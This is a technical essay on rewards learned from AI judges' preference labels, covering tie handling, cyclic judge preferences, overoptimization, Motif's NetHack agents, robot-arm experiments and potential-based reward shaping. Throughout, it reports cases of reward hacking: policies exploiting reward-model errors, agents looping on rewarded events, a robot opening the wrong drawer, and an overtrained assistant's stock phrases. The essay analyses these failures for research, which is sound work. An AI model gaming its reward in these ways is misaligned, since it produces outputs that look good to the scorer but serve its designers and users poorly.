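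A reward model's accuracy is also a poor guide to the quality of the final policy. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from different prompts, and the less accurate model led to the better policy. That model had learned from the more accurate labels, which agreed with people 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the other set.

### When the judge declines to choose

Motif's judge can answer "none", and Klissarov and colleagues keep these pairs in training. For a pair of observations with predicted probability *P* that the first is better, the full penalty is

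$$-\Big(\mathbb{1}[y=1]\log P + \mathbb{1}[y=2]\log(1-P) + \mathbb{1}[y=\varnothing]\log\sqrt{P(1-P)}\Big)$$

where *y* is the label and ∅ means "none". The logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, so the last term equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log P + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-P)$$

A soft label of one half for each response gives the same penalty. It is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

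The 5% to 10% of pairs with identical messages, up to 50,000 of the 500,000, have no effect on training because Motif's reward network gives both sides the same score whatever its parameters.

Klissarov and colleagues let the judge answer "none" instead of choosing a message because they expected this to reduce noise from mistaken answers. But "none" can mean either that two messages are equally good or that the judge doesn't have enough information to compare them. A reworded version of Motif's prompt invites the judge to answer "none" when it is very uncertain, and training then treats the two messages as equally good. If a message's value depends heavily on context that the judge can't see, its score moves toward those of dull messages.

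The alternative is to drop ties. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained robot policies on recorded data, using a vision-language model to compare pairs of images. They left out every pair in which the model found no discernible difference. In a simulated drawer-opening task, a policy trained this way on recordings of random movements succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true reward.

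Suppose a judge makes 100 comparisons between the same two kinds of observation, preferring the first kind 30 times and the second 10 times, and declining to choose 60 times. Motif's method counts each tie as half a win for both sides, so the first kind scores 60 out of 100, which fits a reward gap of 0.41. If the ties are dropped, the first kind wins 30 of 40 comparisons and the gap rises to 1.10, which makes a weak preference look fairly strong.

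If every comparison between two observations is a tie, dropping the ties leaves no direct constraint on the difference between their rewards. This could be a particular problem near the end of a task, when the judge can no longer distinguish a drawer that is almost open from one that is fully open. The reward network will still give the two slightly different scores, and training will push the policy toward whichever scores higher.

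Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to give ties a probability of their own. In a version that Roger Davidson published in 1970, the chances of a win for *a*, a win for *b* and a tie are in the ratio

$$e^{r(a)} : e^{r(b)} : \nu\, e^{(r(a)+r(b))/2}$$

where ν sets how common ties are in general. Fitted to the 100 comparisons alone, the model gives a ν of about 3.5 and a gap of 1.10, as if the ties weren't there, because ν accounts for all of them. If ν comes from many pairs and is lower than that, the model treats the extra ties as evidence that these two observations are close in value, and the gap falls between 0.41 and 1.10. Davidson's model can thus separate a judge that often declines from a pair that is hard to tell apart. Neither Motif nor the robot system uses it.

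### Cycles

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls this a standard assumption. A judge can violate it by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself.

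Suppose the labels are hard and the three pairs are equally common. The three gaps must add up to zero, and the total penalty is smallest when all of them are zero. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair and gives A, B and C the same score, although the judge clearly prefers one response in each pair. This is fairly harmless, since the reward doesn't push the policy toward any one of the three.

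Uneven sampling changes this. Suppose A and B are common messages and C appears half as often as either. If the designers draw both sides of each pair at random, the pair A–B will turn up twice as often as B–C or C–A. Setting the slope of the total penalty to zero for each score gives

$$2\,\sigma(r_B - r_A) = \sigma(r_C - r_B) = \sigma(r_A - r_C)$$

The solution scores A at 0.42, C at 0 and B at −0.42 (the midpoint is arbitrary). The reward model therefore ranks A above C and C above B, both contrary to the judge's preferences. This ranking comes entirely from how often each message appeared in the recordings.

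An agent's reward rises twice when it moves from B to C and then from C to A. The judge would consider each step a change for the worse, yet it would also prefer A to B. So if the designers ask the judge whether the agent's final behaviour is an improvement, the answer would depend on whether they compare A with B or with C.

This is distillation error that more labels can't remove, because any ranking of the three must contradict the judge on at least one pair. In this example, the best-fitting scores contradict it on two.

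A judge can also be inconsistent without a cycle. If it prefers A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.8, the two score gaps of 1.39 imply that it should prefer A to C with probability 0.94. If it gives 0.7 instead, the labels still rank A above B and B above C, but no scores fit all three probabilities, so the fitted scores again depend on how often each pair appears. Clamped labels are often inconsistent in this way, as in the example of three labels of 0.6.

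### How often judges produce cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had two OpenAI models compare responses from sets of three chatbots, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and the rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 20.9% to 22.9%. Picking the winner of each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were little more consistent than chance.

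Position bias partly caused the cycles. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, it affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles when all three of its preferences stayed the same after the order of the responses was switched. Xu and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors. A judge might, for example, favour A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for detail.

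Later models also give cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. It excludes cases where two of the comparisons already rule out a cycle, so these rates may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

Rates of this size add up when a judge compares many responses. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so a 5% rate would produce about six cycles. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) measured this on 100 prompts, with responses from a small Qwen model, and found that the judge's preferences were often inconsistent once the number of responses was large enough. Using a checklist of separate criteria reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. The paper also notes that cycles may involve only the weaker responses. Such cycles would do less harm, because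 an improving policy stops producing those responses.

However, cycles could become more common as the policy improves. As *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) points out, research on voting has long shown that cycles are common among nearly equal options. If training makes a policy's responses more alike in quality, new comparisons between them will be harder to judge.

All of these rates come from judges of text written by language models, so they don't show how often a judge of game messages or robot images gives contradictory preferences. Motif's judge compares short messages without context, and many of them are about equally dull, so cycles may well be common in its preferences too.

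### Repairs

Changing the judge's prompt does little to make its preferences more consistent. Xu and colleagues found that a checklist slightly reduced inconsistent preferences. They also found that reasoning before the answer reduced position bias but increased inconsistency, and that allowing ties increased both. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found that reasoning made pairwise judgments more accurate but less consistent. Motif's prompt asks for reasoning and allows ties.

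Querying each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced inconsistent preferences by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, compared with showing each pair in one random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, inconsistent preferences became slightly more common, because averaging left many preferences close to one half, where a tiny difference decides the winner.

Soft labels make such tiny differences nearly harmless. In the example with uneven sampling, hard labels put A ahead of B by 0.84. If the judge's three preferences were only 0.51 each, soft labels would reduce that gap to about 0.016. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes TrustJudge, a 2025 method that also uses probabilities to reduce inconsistencies. But soft labels can't help when the judge is confident about all three preferences in a cycle.

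Another option is to filter the data, as *ELSPR* (2025) does for judge training. It treats comparisons as a tournament and uses the resulting graph to remove inconsistent preferences. For a reward model, removing a cycle has the same drawback as removing ties, because no label then pushes the three responses' scores toward each other. Replacing the cycle's three labels with ties would keep the scores equal however often each pair appeared.

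Designers can also control how they sample pairs. Xu and colleagues compared each of 20 chatbots with every other one and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The correlation with a human ranking rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and soft labels gave more accurate scores than counting wins. Motif's 10 million observations were too many to compare every pair, but its designers could have drawn pairs evenly across distinct messages so that common messages didn't dominate.

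A general preference model takes two responses together and predicts which one the judge would prefer. Because it doesn't give each response a separate score, it can represent a cycle. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for a single response. The probability of beating a fixed reference response could serve as that reward, but then the choice of reference matters. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 chatbots in turn as the reference, only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank throughout.

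*Back to Blackwell* introduces PROSPER, a training algorithm designed for inconsistent preferences. In tests on language models with 7 billion parameters, PROSPER outperformed the methods it was compared with. Adapting it to a NetHack agent would be harder because the agent needs a reward at individual steps, and the designers would first have to decide what to compare each step with.

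## How the policy moves off the labelled data

Training pushes the policy toward outputs that the distilled reward model scores too high, so the errors that affect training aren't a random sample of the reward model's errors. Eventually, the policy moves toward outputs unlike any that the judge compared.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a policy can produce ten equally good responses, and the reward model's score for each includes an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. Training leads the policy to the response with the highest score, which is the one with the largest upward error because the responses are equally good. That error averages about 1.5 standard deviations with ten responses to choose from, about 2.5 with 100, and about 3.2 with 1,000. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, but its score for the chosen response is more inflated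 when there are more responses to choose from.

Inflated scores alone don't make the policy's responses worse. In this example true quality doesn't fall, and in the case Gao and colleagues analysed, where true quality is also normally distributed, it keeps rising. The outcome is different if the reward model makes larger errors on worse responses. Suppose 99% of responses are ordinary, with a true quality of 0 and errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are strange, with a true quality of −2. The labelled pairs included almost no strange responses, so the reward model's errors on those responses have a standard deviation of 2.

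| Responses to choose from | Average score of the best ordinary one | Average score of the best strange one | Chance that a strange one wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | −2.00 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.08 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 1.92 | 3.02 | 92% |

As the set of candidates widens, the winning score rises, but the winner's average true quality falls from about −0.1 to about −1.8. Every row uses the same reward model.

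Errors that don't favour any response over another are harmless, however large they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. It ranks all responses correctly, so it can't cause a decline in best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes *n* responses and the reward model picks one. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that an imperfect reward can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, as well as the familiar improvement followed by decline.

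### Leaving the labelled examples

Suppose a judge's score for a summary of *x* sentences is *x*(8 − *x*). The score rises from 7 for one sentence to 12 for two, 15 for three and a peak of 16 for four, then falls to 0 at eight. If all the labelled summaries have one to three sentences, the judge always prefers the longer of two summaries. A simple reward model learns that longer is better, and it agrees with the judge on every held-out pair from the same source.

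A policy that trains on this reward first moves to four-sentence summaries, which the judge ranks highest. It then moves on to eight-sentence summaries, which the judge ranks below one-sentence summaries, and the learned reward rises throughout. Collecting a million more pairs of short summaries wouldn't help, because none of them would include a summary longer than four sentences.

A policy doesn't have to move very far to leave the labelled data. If the starting model writes a certain kind of response once in 100,000 attempts, a set of 10,000 pairs, which contains 20,000 responses, has an 82% chance of including no example of it. A policy that writes only this kind of response can have a KL divergence from the starting model as low as about 11.5, the natural logarithm of 100,000.

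Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse overoptimization as a shift of this kind. The reward model that best fits the starting policy's outputs is generally not the one that best fits the trained policy's outputs. If the network is too simple to represent the rater's preferences exactly, this mismatch remains even with unlimited labels from the starting policy. They demonstrate this with a toy policy that picks points in a square, using a true reward with many peaks and a reward network with only four hidden units. The network ranked points accurately near the policy's starting position. As the policy moved away, the network became less accurate, and the true reward rose and then fell.

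Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" when the policy has moved away from the outputs the reward model learned from. The reward model hasn't changed and would still score the old outputs as well as before. As remedies, they mention retraining the reward model on the latest policy's outputs or having the judge score responses directly.

Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for staleness without new labels. Their method retrains the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy is more likely to produce. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled pairs of summaries and later compared the trained models' summaries with reference summaries. The starting model won 30.1% of these comparisons, a model trained with ordinary PPO won 57.0%, and one trained with two rounds of reweighting won 70.4%. Because the same model provided the labels and judged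 the results, its mistakes can't explain the difference. This suggests that distillation error substantially lowered the win rate from ordinary training.

But the reweighting probably explains only part of the gain. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the starting model. In a separate test, with a large reward model as the rater, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the KL penalty and keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the improvement. The reweighting was also very mild. Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so if the current policy is a million times less likely to produce a pair, that pair counts only about 1.4% less. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

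The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. Those methods also learn from a fixed set of comparisons while the policy moves away from it.

### AlpacaFarm and noisy labels

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, simulated human raters with OpenAI's language models so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. They wanted the simulation to also reproduce the faults of training on human labels, including overoptimization. Whether it did depended on how consistent the simulated raters were.

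The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had trained to follow instructions. The model wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers collected three sets of labels for these pairs. The first set came from crowdworkers. The second came from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, which used different prompts for GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older model called Davinci003. Two of the prompts included a deliberate bias, one toward long responses and the other toward short ones. The researchers flipped 25% of this pool's labels at random to imitate people's inconsistency. The third set came from GPT-4 with a single prompt and no flips.

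For each kind of label, they trained a reward model and optimized against it with PPO, with best-of-*n* sampling, and by fine-tuning the language model on its own best-of-*n* responses. The gold signal was how often the resulting responses beat Davinci003's, as judged by the same kind of rater that supplied the labels, but without the random flips.

With human labels, the win rate rose with the learned reward up to a point and then fell. The 13 annotators with flipped labels reproduced this pattern. In both cases, PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps, and best-of-*n* did best with around 16 responses. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate didn't fall. A researcher who relied on those labels would have concluded that choosing from 1,024 responses works much better than PPO, which strongly contradicts the results from human labels.

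Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels cause overoptimization by making the reward model worse. They measured inconsistency as how often one rating disagreed with the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the 13 annotators with flips, 26% for the same annotators without flips, and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt.

An appendix separates the two sources of inconsistency, using best-of-*n* sampling.

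| Source of labels | No flips | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | Win rate keeps rising | Win rate seems to fall eventually |
| 13 annotators | Win rate keeps rising | Win rate falls, with the strongest effect |

Labels from 13 annotators who often disagreed produced no decline without the random flips, so most of the effect came from the flips. The researchers also tried flipping 17.5% and 35% of the labels, and 25% was the lowest tested rate that caused overoptimization.

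Random flips can make a policy worse, even though they don't systematically favour any kind of response, because a reward model that learns from a limited number of labels can't average them all out. If the flips happen to favour responses that end in a question, the model learns a small bonus for ending in a question and applies it to every such response. Best-of-*n* sampling then selects the responses with the largest accidental bonuses. It doesn't train the language model, so in this experiment selection alone was enough to lower the win rate.

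Flipping 25% of the labels also has much the same effect as having fewer of them. A judge that always prefers A to B would now appear to prefer A only 75% of the time. This halves the average difference in votes between A and B, so it takes at least four times as many labels to measure the preference equally well. The 10,000 noisy labels may therefore have been only as informative as 2,500 clean ones, or fewer. In the noise experiment by Aouad and colleagues, larger datasets kept improving the attainable gain even when noise had changed a third of the labels, which is consistent with this. The AlpacaFarm ablation didn't vary the number of pairs, so it doesn't show whether 100,000 noisy labels would have removed the decline.

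The single GPT-4 prompt is the condition most like an ordinary distilled reward model, because few designers deliberately flip their judge's labels. AlpacaFarm found no overoptimization in that condition, but GPT-4 also judged the responses for the win rate. If GPT-4 and the reward model shared a bias, the win rate would have kept rising while the responses got worse for people.

This kind of gold signal can show an improvement that human raters don't see. When the 13 simulated annotators made the comparisons, PPO on their noisy labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people made the comparisons, the best model trained this way won 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the starting model. A model trained on the single GPT-4 prompt's labels won 50% of human comparisons, and one trained on human labels won 55%. The researchers tested the GPT-4 version after only 30 training steps,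 so its human win rate might have fallen with more training.

The experiment shows that adding enough random noise to simulated labels produces a similar curve, but it doesn't prove that inconsistency causes overoptimization with human labels. People may also have consistent biases that a policy can exploit, such as the preference for longer responses and for lists that Dubois and colleagues found in both their human and simulated raters. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, so even this mild selection moved the outputs far from the typical labelled response.

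All of this evidence comes from older models, released by 2023. It is still useful for comparing conditions, because the researchers changed the labels while keeping the starting model and training methods the same.

### Overtrained assistants

In *Constitutional AI*, an overtrained assistant gives harsh replies and uses stock phrases, which shows what overoptimization can look like in text. In one example, it correctly rejects a claim of white racial superiority and then assures the person that they are valued and worthy.

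Both faults appeared in replies to harmful prompts, where the judge's harmlessness labels presumably mattered most. But the reward model was also trained on people's helpfulness labels, so we can't be sure the judge's labels caused the faults.

The stock phrases could have spread even if the reward model had copied the judge perfectly. Each comparison covers one conversation, and a kind sentence may well make a single reply slightly better. If the sentence raises the reward slightly each time, training favours using it in every reply. The sentence becomes a fault only when it appears in most replies, and nobody can notice that by comparing two replies at a time.

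The harshness may have come partly from the principles given to the judge. The researchers rewrote them to discourage overreactive and accusatory responses, and this seemed to improve the assistant's behaviour. If the old principles led the judge to prefer harsh replies, that was judge error. But the reward model might also have exaggerated a mild preference when it scored replies harsher than any in the labelled pairs. Asking the judge to compare an overtrained reply with one from earlier in training would help distinguish these explanations.

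### Fewer pairs for NetHack agents

Motif's agents learn from scratch, so there is no starting model whose outputs the judge could label, and it labels observations from other agents instead. An agent trained on Motif's reward can go well beyond these observations, and Klissarov and colleagues report that it sometimes performed twice as well as the agents that supplied them.

One study tested how much the labelled pairs matter by removing some of them, retraining the reward model and then training new agents on the learned reward and the game score together. One series of tests removed every pair that included an observation from an episode scoring above 1,300, 1,000, 700 or 400. Another removed observations from both the best and the worst episodes, cutting 5%, 15%, 25% or 35% from each end.

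Performance dropped only slightly as long as about 100,000 of the original 500,000 pairs remained, as with a maximum score of 700 or a cut of 25% from each end. It collapsed when only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained, as with a maximum of 400 or a cut of 35%.

These tests reduced both the size and the variety of the dataset. A pair is kept only if both its observations are, so cutting 25% from each end keeps about a quarter of the pairs, or 125,000. Cutting 35% keeps about 9%, or 45,000. The collapse may have happened because 45,000 pairs were too few, or because average episodes lack important messages. Training a reward model on 45,000 pairs drawn at random from the full dataset would help separate these causes.

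A reward learned from images can also fail when there are too few labels. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that agents trained on preference labels almost completely failed to learn in ALFRED, a set of navigation tasks. The paper attributes this to the small number of labels, 75 per task.

Klissarov and colleagues compared the performance of agents trained with different reward models. None of these results measures overoptimization, which would require following a single agent through training. An agent with a poor reward model may never have learned to play well, rather than having improved and then declined. The game score was also part of these agents' reward, so it can't serve as an independent gold signal.

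The tests show that Motif's reward model can be useful beyond the level of play it learned from. Removing every episode that scored above 700 from its training data reduced performance only slightly, although good agents would score higher than that. This is probably because the model reads only messages. A stronger agent kills more monsters and opens more doors, but the messages for these events stay much the same. Its play can therefore change a great deal while most of the reward model's inputs still resemble its training data.

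### Evidence from robots

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a curve that plots a reward distilled from a judge's labels against a gold signal as a game-playing or robotic agent trains. Such a curve should be easy to make in a simulator, which can record the task reward throughout training without adding it to the agent's reward.

Several robotics papers report related results. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) compares a reward learned from a language model's labels with the task reward step by step within individual attempts, but not across stages of training. One version of the learned reward stayed unexpectedly high for about 15 steps, and the researchers suspect labelling errors. In *VARP*, Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) included the current policy's performance when fitting the reward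 model, and raised returns by 20% to 30% on simulated walking and running tasks. This gain is consistent with outdated rewards having limited the robots' performance, but it alone doesn't show that the original reward led to a decline.

Many robot systems also change the reward model during training. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the system collects new labels after each attempt, retrains the reward model on all the labels so far, and recalculates the rewards for past experience. A plot of the learned reward over time would reflect changes in both the robot's behaviour and the scoring.

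The closest result with a fixed reward model comes from *CriticHack*, where Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, an existing model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Luo and colleagues don't describe Robometer as distilled from a judge's preference labels, so the experiment is evidence about learned rewards in general.

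Before this training, the simulated robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's score raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own measure of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. On a physical robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's measure.

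Robometer ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and scored low, so they were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Their version multiplies the starting probability of an attempt with score *r* by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With a strong penalty (a large β), a type of attempt becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. If every attempt of a given type had that type's average score, a β of 1 would raise successes from 17% to 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%.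 Attempts in which the robot achieved little would become less common.

The robot was already opening the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, so this didn't require unfamiliar behaviour. The reward model only had to score that mistake well above a typical attempt, not above opening the right drawer.

The success rate itself fell in both runs that optimized the policy more strongly on a restricted version of the task. In these runs, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, which the robot's controller turned into movements. Trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, and wrong-drawer failures became dominant.

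## Repeating rewarded events to collect dense rewards

An agent rewarded at every step can raise its total reward by repeating a high-scoring event. Suppose the message "The door opens." brings a reward of 1 each time it appears, and the agent can open and close the same door forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one opening every two steps, the loop has a discounted return of about 50. Walking to a staircase 30 steps away for a single reward of 2 has a discounted return of about 1.5, so the agent earns more by staying at the door.

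The problem comes from adding up the scores, and it can occur even when the judge is right that an opening door is a good sign and the reward model copies that judgment perfectly. Motif's judge compared single messages, so its labels don't show whether the hundredth opening of a door is as good as the first. Christiano and colleagues had a better basis for adding rewards, because they fitted the rewards so that the total over a clip predicted which clip people preferred.

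A language model that gets one reward for a whole response can't collect that reward repeatedly, so this is mainly a problem for game-playing and robotic agents.

### Loops in NetHack

When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division by message counts from Motif's reward, the agent fell into "never-ending loops". The judge had encouraged attempts to interact with objects such as armour and weapons, which is standard play because better equipment makes a character stronger. But the agent had no actions for using those objects in this version of the task, so it kept pursuing a goal it couldn't achieve. They call the division critical, but Motif was robust to its other settings. They plot the scores but don't give figures for the drop.

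Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of removing the count division, but for a reward that doesn't come from a judge. They compared ONI with a baseline that rewards each message according to how similar its words are to those in a description of the goal. This baseline performed about as well as Motif and ONI on several tasks with the count division, but its success rate was zero on all three tasks they tested without it. This supports the general point about dense rewards, but it doesn't show how badly a distilled reward would do without the division.

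Much of the baseline's success with the division may come from the division itself. When Zheng and colleagues gave the baseline two opposite goals, collecting gold without killing monsters and killing monsters without collecting gold, the two resulting agents behaved almost identically. The reward evidently carried little information about the goal, but the division still encouraged the agents to find new messages. Variety alone is probably not enough, though, because Motif's control agent, which got the same reward for every message, was not competitive.

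### Dividing by a count

Motif divides each score by *N*³, where *N* is the message's count for the episode. Klissarov and colleagues also tried other exponents β, including the β = 0 that led to the endless loops. They describe *N* as the number of times the message was "previously found", which taken literally would mean dividing by zero the first time a message appears. Zheng and colleagues use the same formula but count how many times the caption has been found in the episode, so *N* presumably starts at 1.

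On that reading, a message with a score of 1 earns the following totals.

| β | 10 appearances | 1,000 appearances | 1,000,000 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no division) | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The total reward from repeating a message keeps growing slowly if β is 1, but has a limit if β is above 1. At Motif's setting, the second appearance earns an eighth as much reward as the first and the tenth earns a thousandth, so repeating one message can add only about 20% to the reward for seeing it once.

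This limit applies to each exact message, and many NetHack messages differ only slightly. "$ - 3 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces." have separate counts, as do "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" If an agent could produce 100 such variants worth 1 each, it would earn 100 from their first appearances, but only 1.2 from producing one of them 100 times. NetHack also joins messages on one screen, as in "You hit it. You are beginning to feel hungry." Fifty short messages could form 2,450 ordered pairs, each with its own count. In one ONI experiment, the agents encountered about 70,000 distinct captions during training. Neither group reports an agent that exploited these variants, but the division wouldn't prevent it.

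Some variants of a message should earn the full reward because they describe separate achievements, such as "Welcome to experience level 3." and the same message for level 4. A count that ignored numbers would stop the gold loop but also reduce the reward for gaining levels.

The opposite problem occurs when a useful act always produces the same message. "You descend the stairs." is among Motif's most preferred messages, and the Oracle is more than five levels down. If each descent shows this message, the agent gets 1/125 as much reward for the fifth descent as for the first. The learned reward therefore gives the agent little reason to keep descending unless deeper levels bring new messages. The agent also gets almost no reward for killing the same kind of monster after the first few times, although a NetHack character needs the experience.

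The counts reset at the start of each episode. Without the reset, an agent would, early in training, stop getting a reward for opening doors and might forget how to open them. But with the reset, the agent also gets the full reward for the easiest messages in every episode, however skilled it becomes. The reset doesn't give the agent a reason to die, because the agent's return covers only the current episode.

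### Rewards for staying alive

Because Motif's median cut removes nearly all penalties, living longer can add to the agent's total but hardly ever reduce it.

Suppose good messages earn a reward of 0.8 and bad ones −0.8, and 60% of the messages an agent sees are bad. The agent then loses 0.16 per message on average and would do better to end the episode early. Setting the negative rewards to zero turns this loss into an average gain of 0.32 per message. This removes the incentive to die early, but creates an incentive to survive that doesn't come from the judge's preferences.

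Count division weakens this reward, because an agent that waits and sees familiar messages soon earns almost nothing. An agent has to keep finding new messages to gain from surviving longer. The division would also weaken any penalties the designers kept. If the first kick at a kitten carried a penalty of 1, a thousand kicks with the same message would carry a total penalty of only 1.2.

The agent trained only on the learned reward lived longer than the score-trained one, as expected from a reward without penalties, but this isn't strong evidence that the cut was the cause. Surviving is also part of playing well, so the judge's preferences could have encouraged it directly. The game score also consists mostly of gains, yet the agent trained on it rushed into danger. Klissarov and colleagues found that changing the cut-off had little effect on the game score, but they don't report how long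 the agents lived at each cut-off, which would show how much the cut contributes.

If a task ends when the agent succeeds, rewarding the agent for every step the episode continues also rewards it for not finishing. Suppose a robot arm receives 0.9 for each step it stays beside its goal, and 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering beside the goal forever is worth 90.

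### Rewarding changes in the score

Another way to prevent loops is to reward a change in the score instead of the score itself. Opening the door would then bring a reward, and closing it would take the reward back. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designers choose a potential Φ, a number for each state of the environment, and add this to the task reward:

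$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the state before the step and *s′* the state after it. When γ is 1, the additions over *T* steps cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the agent returns to its starting state, the potential is the same at the start and end, so the rewards around the loop sum to zero, whatever the potential function.

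When γ is below 1, the discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For a closed loop this equals (γᵀ − 1)Φ(*s*₀), which is no longer zero. With a γ of 0.99, a ten-step loop from a state with a potential of 1 lowers the agent's return by about 0.1. The same loop from a state with a potential of −1 raises the return by about 0.1, which looks like a loophole.

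Under potential-based shaping, repeating a rewarded event gives no advantage in the long run, because leaving the loop earns the same total shaping reward. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) explain in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* that the term γᵀΦ(*s*ₜ) at the final step shrinks to zero if the episode continues forever and the potential Φ is bounded. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(*s*₀) for every policy. Adding the same amount to every policy's return can't change which policy is best, even if the potential is badly wrong.

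When episodes end, shaping also requires the potential of every terminal state to be zero, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) note in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Otherwise the last term of the sum remains and favours some endings over others.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a small example in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the final state in two steps and loses 0.1 whenever it chooses to stay. They tried four potentials, one with values 10 to 20 times the task reward, and the best policy was the same each time. However, the final state's potential was apparently not always zero, because a potential of 1 in every state lowered the best return from 0.9 to 0.71. If the final state's potential had been set to zero, the best return would have fallen to −0.1.

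A different potential would change the best policy in the same example. If the final state had a potential of −10 and the others had zero, finishing would bring 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2, while an agent that never finished would lose at most 1. The guarantee holds even when the scores are wrong, but only if the designers handle the end of the episode correctly.

Shaping with a terminal potential of zero also removes the robot arm's incentive to hover. Each step beside the goal gives a reward of −0.009, and reaching the goal gives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

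### Distilled scores as potentials

Designers can use a distilled reward model's score as a potential. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, but this doesn't matter because adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes all policies' returns by the same amount.

Müller and Kudenko tried this with robots, training a network on a small vision-language model's preferences between pairs of camera images. They mapped the network's score to a range of 0 to 0.9, set it to zero in terminal states, and used it to shape a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The 0.9 limit keeps the reward for the final step positive, which makes the goal easier to learn.

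Their system collects new labels and retrains the potential as the policy improves, then recalculates the shaping rewards for stored experience. Devlin and Kudenko had already shown that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes over time. Müller and Kudenko report faster learning on MetaWorld and on a simulated kitchen, even though labels from small models are less accurate. They argue that wrong labels reduce this speed-up but don't change which policy is best.

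The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, and training may stop long before finding it. A misleading potential can lead the agent to explore in the wrong places, so the final policy can still be worse than it would have been without shaping.

The method also requires a task reward. Without one, correct shaping gives every policy the same return, so there is nothing to learn. It therefore can't replace the learned reward in Motif's runs that don't use the game score, or teach a robot to backflip when there is no task reward.

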